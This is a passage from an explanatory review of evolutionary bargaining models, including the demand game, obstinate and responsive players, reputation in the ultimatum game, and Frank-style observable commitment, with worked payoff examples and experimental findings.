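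*Power by Association* (2020) extends this from individuals to groups. In its models, power affects both the positions of the two people bargaining and the conventions that develop between their social groups. In several versions of the model, a person can benefit from belonging to a group with powerful members, because others have learned what to expect from that group. Young's condition for an equal split, that both sides be alike in their information and in how they value their shares, is thus harder to meet than it looks, since a group's size and the resources of a few of its members can also affect what everyone in it receives.

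## Committing in advance to a demand or an offer

Schelling's argument applies only when an opponent learns of a commitment in time to give way to it, and the demand game has no such opponents. Economists have added them to the game to find out whether selection favours players who commit themselves or players who adjust to an opponent's commitment.

### Obstinate and responsive players

Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, studied a population in which players may recognise each other's strategies before they bargain. Obstinate players make a fixed claim regardless of their opponent's strategy. Responsive players claim whatever an obstinate opponent leaves for them, and split equally with each other. The table shows what the strategy in each row earns from a sum of 10, for three obstinate strategies and the responsive one.

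| Strategy | Against modest | Against fair | Against greedy | Against responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (always claims 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fair (always claims 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Greedy (always claims 7) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Responsive | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Responsive players always reach an agreement, which lets greedy players exploit them. In an entirely responsive population everybody earns 5, but a greedy newcomer earns 7. Greedy players therefore spread, though they get nothing when they meet each other. If g is their share of the population, they earn 7(1 − g) on average, and responsive players earn 5(1 − g) + 3g. Greedy players stop spreading when the two averages are equal, at g = 0.4. Both types then earn an average of 4.2 instead of 5, because 16 per cent of encounters are between two greedy players.

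A still higher claim does better in this mixture. An obstinate newcomer who claims 8 gets it from the 60 per cent of players who are responsive, and so earns 4.8 on average. In general, if obstinate players claim a fraction d of the sum, their share of the population at equilibrium is g = 2d − 1. When they claim 90 per cent, they make up four fifths of the population and the average payoff is only 1.8 out of 10. When they claim the whole sum, they take over the population and nobody earns anything.

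Fair players avoid this fate because they get 5 from each other as well as from responsive players. In a population of only fair and responsive players, everybody earns 5, and a newcomer who claims more earns something only from the responsive ones. A claim of 7 earns more than 5 on average only if more than five in seven players are responsive, and a claim of the whole 10 does so only if more than half are. Ellingsen proved that a population is neutrally stable if more than half of it is fair and the rest responsive, meaning that rare newcomers can't do better than the existing players, although some may do equally well. No other population is neutrally stable, so the only stable outcome is an equal split.

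Ellingsen's 1995 version of *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* describes the winning strategy as accepting any offer of half or more and refusing anything less. The other player can see this minimum and gives way to it, unlike proposers in the two-offer game.

### How the equal split breaks down

The equal split is still vulnerable to drift. Fair and responsive players earn the same when they meet only each other, so selection doesn't determine their proportions. Modest or greedy newcomers shift the balance towards responsive players, who earn more than fair players against both types (7 rather than 5 against a modest opponent, and 3 rather than nothing against a greedy one). Insisting on half is therefore weakly dominated, like refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game.

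Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, simulated 100 players who could claim any multiple of a tenth of the sum or use a responsive strategy. Players occasionally copied others who had done well, but 1 per cent of the time they adopted a random strategy instead. In a small change from the usual rules, when two claims left part of the sum over, the players shared the whole sum in proportion to their claims. Without the responsive strategy, the population soon settled on equal splits and stayed there.

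With the responsive strategy, equal splits lasted a long time and then collapsed. In a typical run of 50,000 periods, responsive players gradually replaced many of the fair players, helped by a short-lived group who claimed only a fifth. Around period 23,000, a few mutants began to claim the whole sum. They did so well against responsive players that they took over, which left no one to accept their demand. For almost 10,000 periods, most bargains failed or gave very unequal shares, until equal splits returned.

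Recovery is possible because of the payoffs. Among players who claim everything, fair players earn 5 whenever they meet each other or a responsive player. Players who claim everything earn 10 from responsive players and nothing from each other. Fair players therefore do better as soon as they outnumber responsive ones. No such recovery was possible in the two-offer game, because players who made and accepted low offers did well with each other.

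How long a breakdown lasts depends on how players copy one another. When players copied the most successful of five others, claims differed from half by an average of 22 per cent of the sum, and the average payoff was 0.30 of the sum. When they copied the most successful player in the whole population, the average difference fell to 3 per cent and the average payoff rose to 0.46. Breakdowns were then more frequent but much shorter, because the population moved quickly from one strategy to the next until it reached the fair one. These figures come from runs in which all players reconsidered their strategies at the same time, once every 50 periods. Stronger selection also brought claims closer to half in most of the other settings.

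The breakdowns depend on a continuing supply of mutants. Carpenter (2002) had also simulated Ellingsen's strategies in *Evolutionary Models of Bargaining*. According to Dawid and Dermietzel, that study used 1,000 players and no mutation, and its results stayed close to the replicator dynamics. The population reached equal splits as long as it started with enough fair players.

### When the size of the sum varies

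Ellingsen found that the result changes when the size of the sum is uncertain enough. Responsive players then survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some bargains fail.

Suppose, for example, that the sum is equally likely to be 6 or 14, and that obstinate players claim a fixed amount while responsive players can see the sum and adjust. Two players who always claim 5 agree only when the sum is 14, so they average 2.5 each. A responsive newcomer who meets one of them gets 1 when the sum is 6 and 9 when it is 14, an average of 5. Because the newcomer earns more, responsive players spread.

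But greedy players can again invade a population of responsive players. Responsive players average 5 with each other, while an obstinate player who always claims 6 gets 6 from them whatever the size of the sum. Two obstinate players fail to agree when the sum is small, which limits their spread. The population settles at half obstinate and half responsive, where everyone averages 4.5 and one encounter in eight fails. No other fixed claim would earn a newcomer more.

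This example depends on obstinate players being unable to adjust their demands even to the size of the sum. If they could see the sum and insist on half of it, variation in its size would not hurt them when they played each other. The equal split is therefore most secure when both players know the size of the sum.

### Pretending to be obstinate

Responsive players in Ellingsen's model always recognise an obstinate opponent. Dawid and Dermietzel note that Ellingsen attributes this to truthful communication but does not describe how it works. The omission matters because a responsive player would gain by pretending to be a greedy one.

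Models of reputational bargaining allow this pretence. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) surveys them and describes the standard model, by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul. Two players make incompatible claims, and either can give in at any time. Both lose from delay. Obstinate players never give in, while flexible players hold out for a while, hoping the opponent will give in first.

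Suppose that both players claim 7 out of 10 and that each day of delay reduces the value of an agreement by a tenth. A player who gives in gets 3, so waiting another day loses 0.3. If the opponent gives in first, the player gets 7, a gain of 4. A flexible player is willing to keep waiting only if the opponent has about a 7.5 per cent chance of giving in each day (0.3 divided by 4). If 5 per cent of players are obstinate, all the flexible ones have given in after about 40 days.

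Waiting gains the flexible players nothing on average. Each expects a payoff worth 3, the same as from giving in at once, so two flexible players together lose 40 per cent of the sum. Obstinate players earn slightly less, about 2.997, because they sometimes meet each other and never agree. Flexible players can't do worse than obstinate ones because they can imitate them for as long as doing so is to their advantage.

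A tiny cost of being flexible would reverse the difference of 0.003. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, assume such a cost because flexible behaviour is more sophisticated. They show that a stable population must then contain obstinate players, however small the cost. In the example, with a cost of 0.03, or 0.3 per cent of the sum, the two types would do equally well when about 14 per cent of players were obstinate.

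That population would not yet be stable against higher claims. Flexible players never claim 8, so anyone who did would reveal themselves as obstinate, and flexible opponents would give in immediately. For the population to be stable, some players must therefore refuse higher claims. Abreu and Sethi found that a stable population which contains obstinate players with one claim must also contain obstinate players who claim the remainder. If some always claim 7, others always claim 3. Players who always claim 3 agree with an opponent who claims 7, but never with one who claims 8.

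Such a pair can exist for any claim above half, together with flexible players if the cost of flexibility is small enough. Flexible players can thus survive but can't take over the population. How much the population wastes depends on which pair it contains. If the claims are close to half, players have little to fight over, while two flexible players who both hold out for 9 can expect only 1 each. Abreu and Sethi's 2001 version of the paper describes outcomes ranging from immediate agreement to the loss of the entire sum. Obstinate players are most common at these two extremes.

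This result is weaker than Ellingsen's because it explains why some people are obstinate but doesn't predict that they will insist on half. The cost of flexibility and the limits on recognition are both plausible additions, so the equal split in Ellingsen's model looks less inevitable. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, add that the right pairs of obstinate players must be present in the starting population.

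Their own experiment tested whether people imitate obstinate opponents. Subjects took turns offering ways to split a sum that shrank by 10 per cent each round, and in some treatments their opponent might be a robot that always demanded 70 per cent. Some treatments also let either player leave and take a third of the sum. A robot's demand gives the other player only 30 per cent, so in theory a self-interested player who meets one should leave, and imitating robots should no longer be profitable.

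When robots were present, subjects imitated them much less if they had the option to leave. This fits Kitcher's objection that a refuser's threat loses its force when others can look elsewhere. Delays also became shorter, but subjects left more often than the theory predicts, sometimes giving up money to avoid an unequal split, so the option saved nothing overall. In an earlier experiment by Embrey and colleagues, which Fanning and Wolitzky describe, subjects also copied the demands of computer players, but many kept asking for half.

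### Agreements that compensate the injured side

The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues have modelled commitments that two players make together before a game, whereas an obstinate player commits alone. Whoever proposes the agreement pays to arrange it, and a player who accepts it and then breaks it must compensate the other. The best-known version, from 2013, is about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it can't show whether such agreements would raise offers in the Ultimatum Game.

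When the proposer bears the cost of arranging an agreement, players who keep agreements but never propose them have an advantage. If cooperation is worth 5 to each partner and arranging the agreement costs 1, the proposer ends up with 4 and the player who accepts gets 5. Han and colleagues found more cooperation when proposers insisted on sharing the cost.

### Adding commitment to the ultimatum game

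Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested whether responders benefit from being able to bind themselves. In their experiment, 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargained in pairs over 12 euros, which they could divide only in whole euros. If bargaining failed, the proposer received 2 euros and the responder nothing. Subjects kept the same role for 16 rounds and faced a new opponent in each.

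One group played an ordinary ultimatum game. In another, the responder set a binding minimum acceptable offer, which the proposer saw before making an offer. In the last group, both players committed at the same time to the least they would accept, and each saw the other's commitment before the proposer made an offer.

If both players care only about money and only the responder can commit, the responder should insist on 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the 2 euros they would get if bargaining failed. Nowak and colleagues describe a similar reversal when proposers know exactly whom they face. The responder should also insist on 10 when both players can commit, provided the proposer allows for some uncertainty about the responder. A proposer who commits to offering 6 and meets a responder committed to 7 gets only 2, but could have kept 5 by waiting and offering 7.

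The table compares these predictions with the estimated differences from the ultimatum game in the last round.

| Who could commit | Predicted payoffs (proposer, responder) | Responder's gain | Rise in agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12, 0 | – | – |
| Responder only | 2, 10 | €2.31 | 21 percentage points |
| Both | 2, 10 | €2.42 | 26 percentage points |

Responders used commitment and earned more by doing so, but they mostly committed to 6, an equal split, and nobody committed to 10. When only responders could commit, about a fifth of them asked for 7 or more, and this share hardly changed with experience. When both could commit, proposers did so too, although they had no theoretical reason to. By the end, nearly all commitments on both sides were 5 or 6.

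The responders' gain came from more frequent agreement and not from the proposers, whose payoffs in the last round were not significantly different from those in the ultimatum game. A failed bargain wastes 10 of the 12 euros, since the proposer still receives 2, so a rise of 21 to 26 percentage points in the agreement rate saves 2.1 to 2.6 euros per pair, which is about what responders gained. Commitment helped responders mainly because it let proposers know which offers would fail, and almost every bargain succeeded in the later rounds.

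Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that responders used their advantage less aggressively than proposers used theirs in the ultimatum game. This is true of shares of the whole 12 euros, but not of shares of the 10 euros at stake, which is the measure used in the theory. The proposer is sure of the other 2 euros. Proposers in the ultimatum game offered 40 per cent on average, which left them with 7.2 euros, or 5.2 of the 10 at stake. A responder who commits to 6 euros asks for 6 of those 10. Both proposers and responders claimed much less than self-interest predicts.

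Responders had good reason to be careful about committing to a high demand. A proposer who faces a commitment of 9 keeps 3 euros by giving in and gets 2 by making an offer that fails, so punishing the responder costs only 1 euro. Against a commitment of 6, it costs 4. The proposer is now in the responder's usual position, and may reject a greedy commitment as a responder might reject a greedy offer.

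Chlaß and Miettinen favour two explanations. The first is reciprocity, in which a responder who commits to half leaves the proposer a good outcome and the proposer responds in kind. The second is that people care about having equal opportunities as well as equal payoffs, and a moderate commitment reduces the proposer's usual power. In a separate test of moral reasoning, subjects who often appealed to equal rights also tended to behave as the second explanation predicts. They think a simple dislike of unequal payoffs fits less well because it doesn't explain why commitments were closer to half than offers in the ultimatum game. Random mistakes also don't explain why some proposers committed to half when waiting would have been safer.

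The group in which both sides could commit behaved much like Ellingsen's stable population, where most players insist on exactly half. This can't show that selection produced the behaviour, since subjects may have brought a norm of equal division with them. The experiment also guaranteed that commitments would hold. In a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Chlaß and Miettinen summarise, responders chose how much it would cost them to back down. Proposers conceded more to responders who couldn't profitably back down, but many responders chose a cost too low to bind them.

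## Known refusals: the reputation model of Nowak, Page and Sigmund

In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, proposers saw a binding minimum before they made an offer. Responders can seldom bind themselves this way outside the laboratory, but proposers may hear how they have behaved with others. Nowak and colleagues added this information to their two-offer game and found that it can keep refusals in the population. A responder who accepts a low offer gains a little at once, but later proposers who hear about it may offer less.

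### A small cut for lenient responders

As before, each player offers either h or l and decides whether to accept the low offer. The new assumption is that players who normally make the high offer sometimes learn that a responder would accept the low one, and offer that instead. Responders who accept low offers therefore receive h − a on average from these players, while those who refuse low offers still receive h. With h = 0.4 and l = 0.1, for example, a is 0.1 if a third of these players do so. The table gives the new payoffs for these values.

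| Strategy (offer, minimum) | Against low | Against lenient | Against fair | Against grasping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (l, l) | 1 | 1 − l + h − a = 1.2 | h − a = 0.3 | l = 0.1 |
| Lenient (h, l) | 1 − h + l + a = 0.8 | 1 | 1 − a = 0.9 | 1 − h + l = 0.7 |
| Fair (h, h) | 1 − h + a = 0.7 | 1 + a = 1.1 | 1 | 1 − h = 0.6 |
| Grasping (l, h) | 1 − l = 0.9 | 1 − l + h = 1.3 | h = 0.4 | 0 |

Without information, fair and lenient players earn the same when everyone makes high offers, so drift can replace one with the other. With information, a fair player earns 0.1 more than a lenient one in any mixture of the two. They do equally well as proposers, but as responders the fair player gets 0.4 and the lenient one averages 0.3. If the two start in equal numbers, fair players make up nine tenths of the population after about 22 generations under the replicator dynamics.

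Lenient players still have an advantage when they meet low proposers, because they accept what fair players refuse. If a share s of the population makes low offers, a fair player gains a(1 − s) relative to a lenient one from the high proposers and loses ls with the low ones. Fair players therefore do better as long as s is below a/(a + l), which is one half in this example. Even if a is only 0.01, low offers must exceed 9 per cent of the total before they help lenient players. Occasional low offers, which steadily wore down refusals in the original game, no longer do so. (In a small population, though, chance could still outweigh an advantage of 1 per cent.)

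Grasping players also benefit, since high proposers don't cut their offers to people who refuse low ones. They now earn more than low players against anyone who makes high offers, so one can no longer leave them out of the analysis. But Nowak and colleagues showed that they don't change the possible end points. A population still becomes either entirely low or entirely fair, depending on its starting mix.

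### Risk dominance

If the population again contains only low and fair players, with a fraction f of fair ones, a low player earns 1 − 0.7f on average and a fair player earns 0.7 + 0.3f. Fair players therefore take over from any starting share above 30 per cent. In general the threshold is h − a, compared with h when proposers know nothing about the responder.

A population of low players remains stable because a lone fair player earns 0.7 while everyone else earns 1. Information therefore protects fair players once they are common but doesn't help the first ones spread.

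When two strategies are each stable against the other, game theorists call one of them risk-dominant if it does better in a population divided equally between the two. Fair players meet this condition if their threshold is below one half, that is, if

h < 1/2 + a.

The example already met this condition without information, when the threshold was 40 per cent. Adding information closes the other route from fair to low offers, in which drift first replaces fair players with lenient ones.

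Risk dominance matters when mutation and chance can shift the mix of strategies in the population. In a population of 100 with only these two strategies, just over 30 fair players are enough to start a takeover, while low players need just over 70. As with Young's conventions, if mutations are rare, the population should spend nearly all its time in the state that requires more mutations to upset. Nowak and colleagues concluded that with mutation or spatial diffusion, the fair strategy replaces the low one in the long run. This could take a very long time, as it did in the simulations by Axtell and colleagues, because selection works against fair players until there are about 30 of them.

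### When proposers know everything

The largest possible value of a is h − l, or 0.3 in the example. At this value, high proposers know the lowest offer each responder will accept and never offer more. A lenient player offers low players 0.1, just as low players do among themselves, so both types earn 1 in any mixture of the two.

Drift now undermines low offers instead of refusals. If a few fair players appear, a lenient player offers them the 0.4 they insist on and keeps 0.6, while a low player offers 0.1, is refused and gets nothing. Each such arrival therefore increases the number of lenient players relative to low ones. Once lenient players make up more than a quarter of the population (in general, more than l/h), a fair newcomer earns more than 1 and fair players take over.

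No comparable path leads back from a fair population, because low and lenient newcomers both earn less than 1 in it. Nowak and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the game, in which the responder takes the initiative and the proposer reacts.

### The full simulation

Nowak and colleagues then added information to their simulation of the full game, in which 100 players pass on their offers and minimums with small random changes. In each generation, each player played about 50 times in each role, with random partners.

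Every time a responder accepted an offer, a fraction w of the population learned the amount. Proposers normally offered their own p, but if they knew that the responder had accepted less, they offered the lowest such amount. One time in ten, a proposer also tried cutting p by a random amount of up to 0.1. Without these trial cuts, a population in which everyone made the same offer would never find out who would accept less.

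As w increased, average offers and minimums both rose from near zero towards one half, with minimums slightly below offers. Playing more games per generation had a similar effect. Nowak and colleagues averaged these results over 100,000 generations.

A rough calculation shows why the number of games matters as well as the number of people informed. Suppose that everyone normally offers 0.4 and a responder receives a trial offer of 0.33. Refusing it costs 0.33. Accepting it means that each later proposer has a probability w of knowing, and of offering 0.07 less. If the responder has n games left and meets no other trial offers, refusing pays when

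0.07wn > 0.33, or wn > 4.7.

With 49 games left, refusing pays if a tenth of the population hears about each deal. With five left, about 94 per cent would have to hear. Small cuts in an offer are hardly worth refusing, since turning down 0.39 pays only if wn is above 39. This may be why minimums settled slightly below offers.

The two-offer game also suggests why offers keep rising. Suppose that some players offer 0.20 and refuse anything less, while the rest do the same with 0.19. The more demanding players win if they make up more than about a fifth of the population. If the two values are 0.02 and 0.01, they need only about 2 per cent. The higher of two neighbouring values has the larger basin of attraction until both approach one half. Information prevents lenient players from undoing the gains.

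A reputation is easy to acquire in this model because nobody can accept a low offer in secret, all reports are true, and proposers can't avoid a responder whom they expect to be demanding. The last assumption sets aside Kitcher's objection about the choice of partners. However, nobody has to report a responder's refusals, as long as nobody can report that responder accepting less.

### Why offers stop at half

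The simulation allowed only strategies with p + q ≤ 1. Since a proposer who offers p keeps 1 − p, players never demand more as responders than they keep as proposers. Someone who offers 0.6, for example, can demand at most 0.4. Nowak and colleagues justify the restriction by assuming that people don't regard proposing as the inferior role.

The restriction strongly affects the result. Two players who use the same strategy reach agreement only if p is at least as large as q. Together with the restriction, this condition keeps their minimum, q, at or below one half. The simulated populations approach that limit as information improves.

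Without the restriction, full information can push offers towards the whole sum. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge this, and regard it as a perhaps unrealistic complication. It happens because the argument about full information in the two-offer game also applies to offers above half. With offers of 0.9 and 0.8, lenient players can become more common by drift, and once they exceed eight ninths of the population, responders who insist on 0.9 spread. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) similarly argue in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* that selection favours ever higher demands if proposers can recognise committed responders and simply maximise their own payoffs.

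When proposers know little, the restriction should matter less. Suppose the offers are 0.7 and 0.6 and a is 0.02. Players who offer and insist on 0.7 must then make up more than 68 per cent of the population to win, so mutation and chance favour the lower offer. On this reasoning, poor information gives higher offers an advantage only up to slightly above half. But in the simulation, offers come closest to half when information is good, which is when the restriction matters most. The model therefore explains why offers rise well above zero better than it explains why they stop at an equal split.

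Debove, Baumard and André also examined this assumption in *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game* (2015). They reviewed 36 models, sorted them into six families and rebuilt five of the main ones as simulations. They ran the reputation model 20 times with the restriction and 20 times without it.

### When responders can give way

Offers can also stop near half because responders sometimes give way. Zhang (2013), in *Social Learning in the Ultimatum Game*, assumed that proposers know what a responder accepted in the previous generation, but that the responder may now settle for less. When a proposer's usual offer differs from the amount the responder last accepted, the two repeatedly play a game with just those two amounts. They choose at random at first, then pick the option with the higher payoff more and more reliably, until neither wants to change.

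The outcome depends on whether the proposer or the responder learns faster. If the lower amount is small, the proposer stops offering it before the responder stops refusing it, as in Roth and Erev's model. In Zhang's model, slightly higher offers replace any offer below 40 per cent, while only lower offers can replace offers of 50 per cent or more. Between 40 and 50 per cent, both higher and lower offers can replace the current one, and the population's average moves back and forth within that range.

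This agrees well with laboratory offers, but the average depends on how mutation works. When mutations were rare and drawn from the whole range, the long-run average was about 32 per cent. With local mutation, it was close to half. The model also assumes that responders begin each new pairing by refusing half of all low offers, whatever they did before. Zhang defends this assumption by citing repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, in which people cooperate about equally often at the start of each new interaction. But the model doesn't explain why responders go back to refusing after they have learned to accept.

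### Offering what one would accept

Refusals can also survive without any information if people offer others the minimum they would accept themselves. In *A Generalized Adaptive Dynamics Framework can Describe the Evolutionary Ultimatum Game*, Page and Nowak (2001) studied this case, in which a single number is both a player's offer and the smallest offer that player accepts. They describe this as using one's own strategy as a model of the other player's. Later researchers often call the assumption empathy, although it doesn't require concern for the other person.

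Suppose the population's numbers are spread evenly over a narrow band of width ε, centred at p. A player at the centre raises their number by a small amount d. About half the population already accepted this player's offers and now receives d more, so the player gives up d/2 on average.

The increase also changes the outcome with people whose numbers lie between the old value and the new one, a fraction d/ε of the population. These people used to refuse the player's offers, but the player accepted theirs and received about p. Now they accept the player's offers, leaving the player about 1 − p, and the player refuses theirs. Each such change is worth 1 − 2p to the player. Per unit of increase, the total gain is

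(1 − 2p)/ε − 1/2.

This is positive until p reaches 1/2 − ε/4. With a band 0.04 wide, the average rises to 0.49. The incentive to raise one's number is strong when p is lower. At p = 0.2 with the same width, the gain from changed outcomes is thirty times the loss from offering more.

Page and Nowak confirmed the result by simulating 100 players, whose offers and minimums settled close to one half. When offers and minimums evolved separately, both fell close to zero. Page and Nowak also reported that fairness evolves even if only a small fraction of players offer the minimum they would accept.

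In the two-offer game, using a single number for both a player's offer and minimum removes lenient and grasping players. Only low and fair players remain, so refusals can't drift away while offers stay high. But the model doesn't explain why the offer and minimum should remain linked. In a population with offers close to half, a player who kept offering half but accepted less would earn slightly more, by accepting the few offers that others refuse. Real players also don't show such a tight link, since they typically offer well above the average minimum.

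### Meeting the same partner again

Strangers can learn a responder's reputation only if information about past games spreads, but a proposer who deals with the same responder again can rely on memory. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) models such repeated dealings with separate populations of proposers and responders. In each round, the proposer makes a high or low offer and the responder simultaneously decides whether to insist on the high one. Another round follows with probability δ, so a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

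Players can respond to what their partner did in the last round. Fair players always choose high and unfair players always choose low. Compliers start high and then copy their partner's last choice, while anti-compliers start high and then choose the opposite.

A complier in the proposer's role gives responders a reason to insist. Responders who always insist receive h in every round. Those who never insist receive h in the first round and l after that, which lowers their average payoff per round by δ(h − l). This loss has the same role as the parameter a in the reputation model, but it comes from a single partner who remembers.

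Compliers in the responder's role are easier to exploit. They refuse a low offer in the first round, but then copy the proposer and accept low offers. An unfair proposer therefore loses the first round and earns 1 − l in each later one, while a proposer who always offers high earns 1 − h throughout. Low offers pay if

δ(1 − l) > 1 − h, or δ > (1 − h)/(1 − l).

This means an average length of more than (1 − l)/(h − l) rounds. For offers of 0.4 and 0.1, the critical length is three rounds. For the offers of 0.5 and 0.05 in Mandal and colleagues' simulations, it is about 2.1. In a game that lasts ten rounds on average, an unfair proposer facing such a responder would earn 8.55 in total, compared with 5 from offering half every time.

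Below the critical length, a population of compliers in both roles is stable against unfair proposers and responders. Above it, a population making high offers can resist them only if its proposers are compliers and its responders are fair players who insist every time. Mandal and colleagues contrast this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation usually needs a long relationship.

The advantage of short games is partly due to the choice of strategies. When δ is 0.3, 70 per cent of pairs meet only once, so responders have little opportunity to benefit from a refusal. But the model includes no responders that accept a low offer at first and insist on the high offer later. Every type insists from the start, except the unfair type, which never does.

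In longer games, drift is again a problem. When all proposers are compliers, fair responders and complying responders behave identically, since both insist in every round and always receive h. Chance can therefore replace fair responders with complying ones, and unfair proposers can then spread if the game is longer than the critical length. Mandal and colleagues accordingly found that this population is not stable against a combination of unfair proposers and complying responders.

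They also simulated long-run evolution from populations in which everyone was unfair. With 50 players in each role and a selection strength of 1, high offers and high demands were common after 100,000 generations when δ was 0.3. When δ was 0.9, responders who complied with high-offering proposers had almost disappeared and unfair outcomes were more frequent. Most of the remaining fairness came from compliers who proposed to fair responders. Larger populations were also less fair, because chance had less effect in them.

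When both players choose at the same time, proposers get more information than in an ordinary repeated ultimatum game. Normally, a proposer whose offer of half is accepted doesn't learn whether a tenth would have been enough. Here the proposer also sees whether the responder insisted on half, and so can identify lenient responders even when nobody makes a low offer. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that simultaneous choices depart from the standard game and suggest studying a version in which players move in turn.

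Some researchers think that people in one-shot experiments follow habits from repeated bargaining, in which each person sometimes proposes and sometimes responds. Akdeniz and van Veelen object that if two people alternate roles and each takes the whole sum when proposing, both still receive half on average, which is almost as good for them as splitting every sum equally. Enforcing equal splits therefore gains them very little, whereas enforcing cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma makes both players much better off.

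## Commitment as a recognisable disposition: the model of Akdeniz and van Veelen

In the reputation model, proposers learn what a responder has accepted before. Proposers who know nothing about earlier games might instead judge the responder's temperament. A responder who looks likely to get angry at a low offer could then receive a better one, even from a stranger. The economist Robert Frank based a theory of the emotions on this idea, and Akdeniz and van Veelen included it in an evolutionary model of the ultimatum game.

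### Frank's theory of the emotions

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, used the example of blushing to introduce a model of where tastes come from. A blush can give away a lie, but being known as a blusher can also help a person, because others have more reason to trust them. Some dealings go well only if people can commit to actions that will look unattractive later, and a taste for such an action can commit them to it.

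Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) applied the argument to emotions. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, summarises two of its cases. Guilt deters a person from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes a person punish a cheat however much they lose by doing so. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells Frank's example of a farmer whose neighbour lets cattle stray into his wheat. Suing would cost the farmer more than the wheat is worth, so the neighbour can ignore his threats if he expects the farmer to sue only when it pays. But he has a reason to keep the cattle in if he expects the farmer to lose his temper and sue anyway.

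The same reasoning applies to refusals. Suppose that proposers offer strangers 1 out of 10, but offer 4 to a responder whom they recognise as insisting on 4. Such a responder loses 1 with each proposer who doesn't recognise this, and gains 3 with each proposer who does. Insisting on 4 pays if more than a quarter of proposers recognise it. Every refusal still loses money, and all the gain comes from offers the responder accepts.

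*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that this mechanism doesn't require the players to be related or to meet again. But it does require proposers who can predict how another person will react, since a temper has no effect on someone who can't foresee it. The mechanism also doesn't necessarily lead to fairness. A mafia boss who destroys businesses that pay too little protection money collects more if the owners know he will do it.

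### Three traits and one probability

Akdeniz and van Veelen give each player three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is the offer the player makes without information about the responder. The second, m, is the highest demand the player will match when they have that information. The third, q, is the player's own minimum acceptable offer.

Observability, written s, is the probability that a proposer knows the responder's minimum before making an offer. An informed proposer offers exactly that minimum if it is no higher than m; otherwise, the two fail to agree. An uninformed proposer offers p, and the responder accepts if p is at least q.

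A proposer with p = 0.3 and m = 0.6 offers 0.3 when they don't know the responder's minimum. They offer 0.1 if they know the minimum is 0.1, and 0.5 if they know it is 0.5. If they know it is 0.7, the two can't reach an agreement.

In this model, information can raise an offer above the proposer's usual level as well as lower it, whereas in the reputation model it could only lower it. A demanding responder can therefore gain even when everyone else makes and accepts low offers, as in the example of the responder who insists on 4.

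The new model also drops the rule that a player's offer and minimum can't add up to more than 1, so demands can rise above half. It doesn't specify how proposers get their information, which could come from a record of past deals, a face or a manner of speaking. How proposers use the information also evolves, because m is a trait like the other two.

All three traits change by local mutation. In the simulations described below, the mutation rate was 0.01 and the selection strength was 1.

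### From no information to full information

When s is 0, the model is the same as the local-mutation version of the simulation by Rand and colleagues, and it produces the same low offers and minimums. The highest demand a proposer would match does not affect anyone's payoff, so it drifts over the whole range and averages 0.5.

As observability increases, average minimums rise, and so do the offers of uninformed proposers. Akdeniz and van Veelen look more closely at s = 0.3, where a proposer is uninformed in 70 per cent of encounters. At this and every other level up to 0.7, the average uninformed offer stays above the average minimum. Selection also pushes m upwards, because an informed proposer always earns more by matching a demand than by letting the bargain fail, and even matching a demand of 0.9 leaves the proposer 0.1.

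When s is about 0.8 or higher, uninformed offers matter so little that selection no longer keeps them stable. Their average sometimes drifts below the average minimum, and at other times selection raises it above that level again.

When s is 1, proposers never make the uninformed offer, so it drifts around an average of 0.5, which has nothing to do with fairness. The players' roles are the reverse of those at s = 0, as with full information in the reputation model. Responders claim most of the sum, and proposers give way to almost any demand. Responders demand slightly less than most proposers would concede, just as proposers at s = 0 avoid refusals by offering slightly more than most responders require.

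### Why unrecognised responders also receive more

At s = 0.3, most offers come from proposers who know nothing about the responder. These offers rise because a little recognition is enough to make higher minimums advantageous for responders, and uninformed proposers then have to offer more to avoid refusal.

Compare a responder who insists on 0.30 with one who insists on 0.31, and suppose that informed proposers match both demands. The more demanding responder gets 0.01 more in 30 per cent of encounters, an average gain of 0.003. In the other 70 per cent, this responder loses about 0.30 whenever an offer falls between the two minimums. The higher minimum therefore pays as long as fewer than about 1.4 per cent of uninformed offers fall in that gap. In general, if f(q) is the density of uninformed offers at q, a slightly higher minimum pays when

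s > (1 − s) q f(q).

Without observability the left-hand side is zero, so a higher minimum never benefits the responder. With some observability, it does so wherever uninformed offers are scarce. They tend to be scarce around the lower minimums, because proposers leave a margin to avoid refusals. Responders can raise their minimums into this margin at little risk. As they do, uninformed proposers are refused more often, and selection favours those who offer more. Responders who would have accepted less then receive these higher offers too.

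The process slows as offers rise. Raising a minimum of 0.1 by 0.01 benefits the responder if no more than 4.3 per cent of uninformed offers fall between the old and new minimums. At a minimum of 0.5, the limit is below 0.9 per cent, because the responder loses more from each refusal. Proposers also lose less from a refusal when offers are higher, so they have less reason to leave a wide margin.

### Who gains from recognition

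Whether a responder wants their minimum to be known to proposers depends on what uninformed proposers would offer. Suppose they offer 0.3. The table shows what happens to a responder who would accept 0.2 and to one who insists on 0.4.

| Responder's minimum | Responder gets, if proposer knows | Responder gets, if not | Proposer keeps, if they know | Proposer keeps, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
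| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

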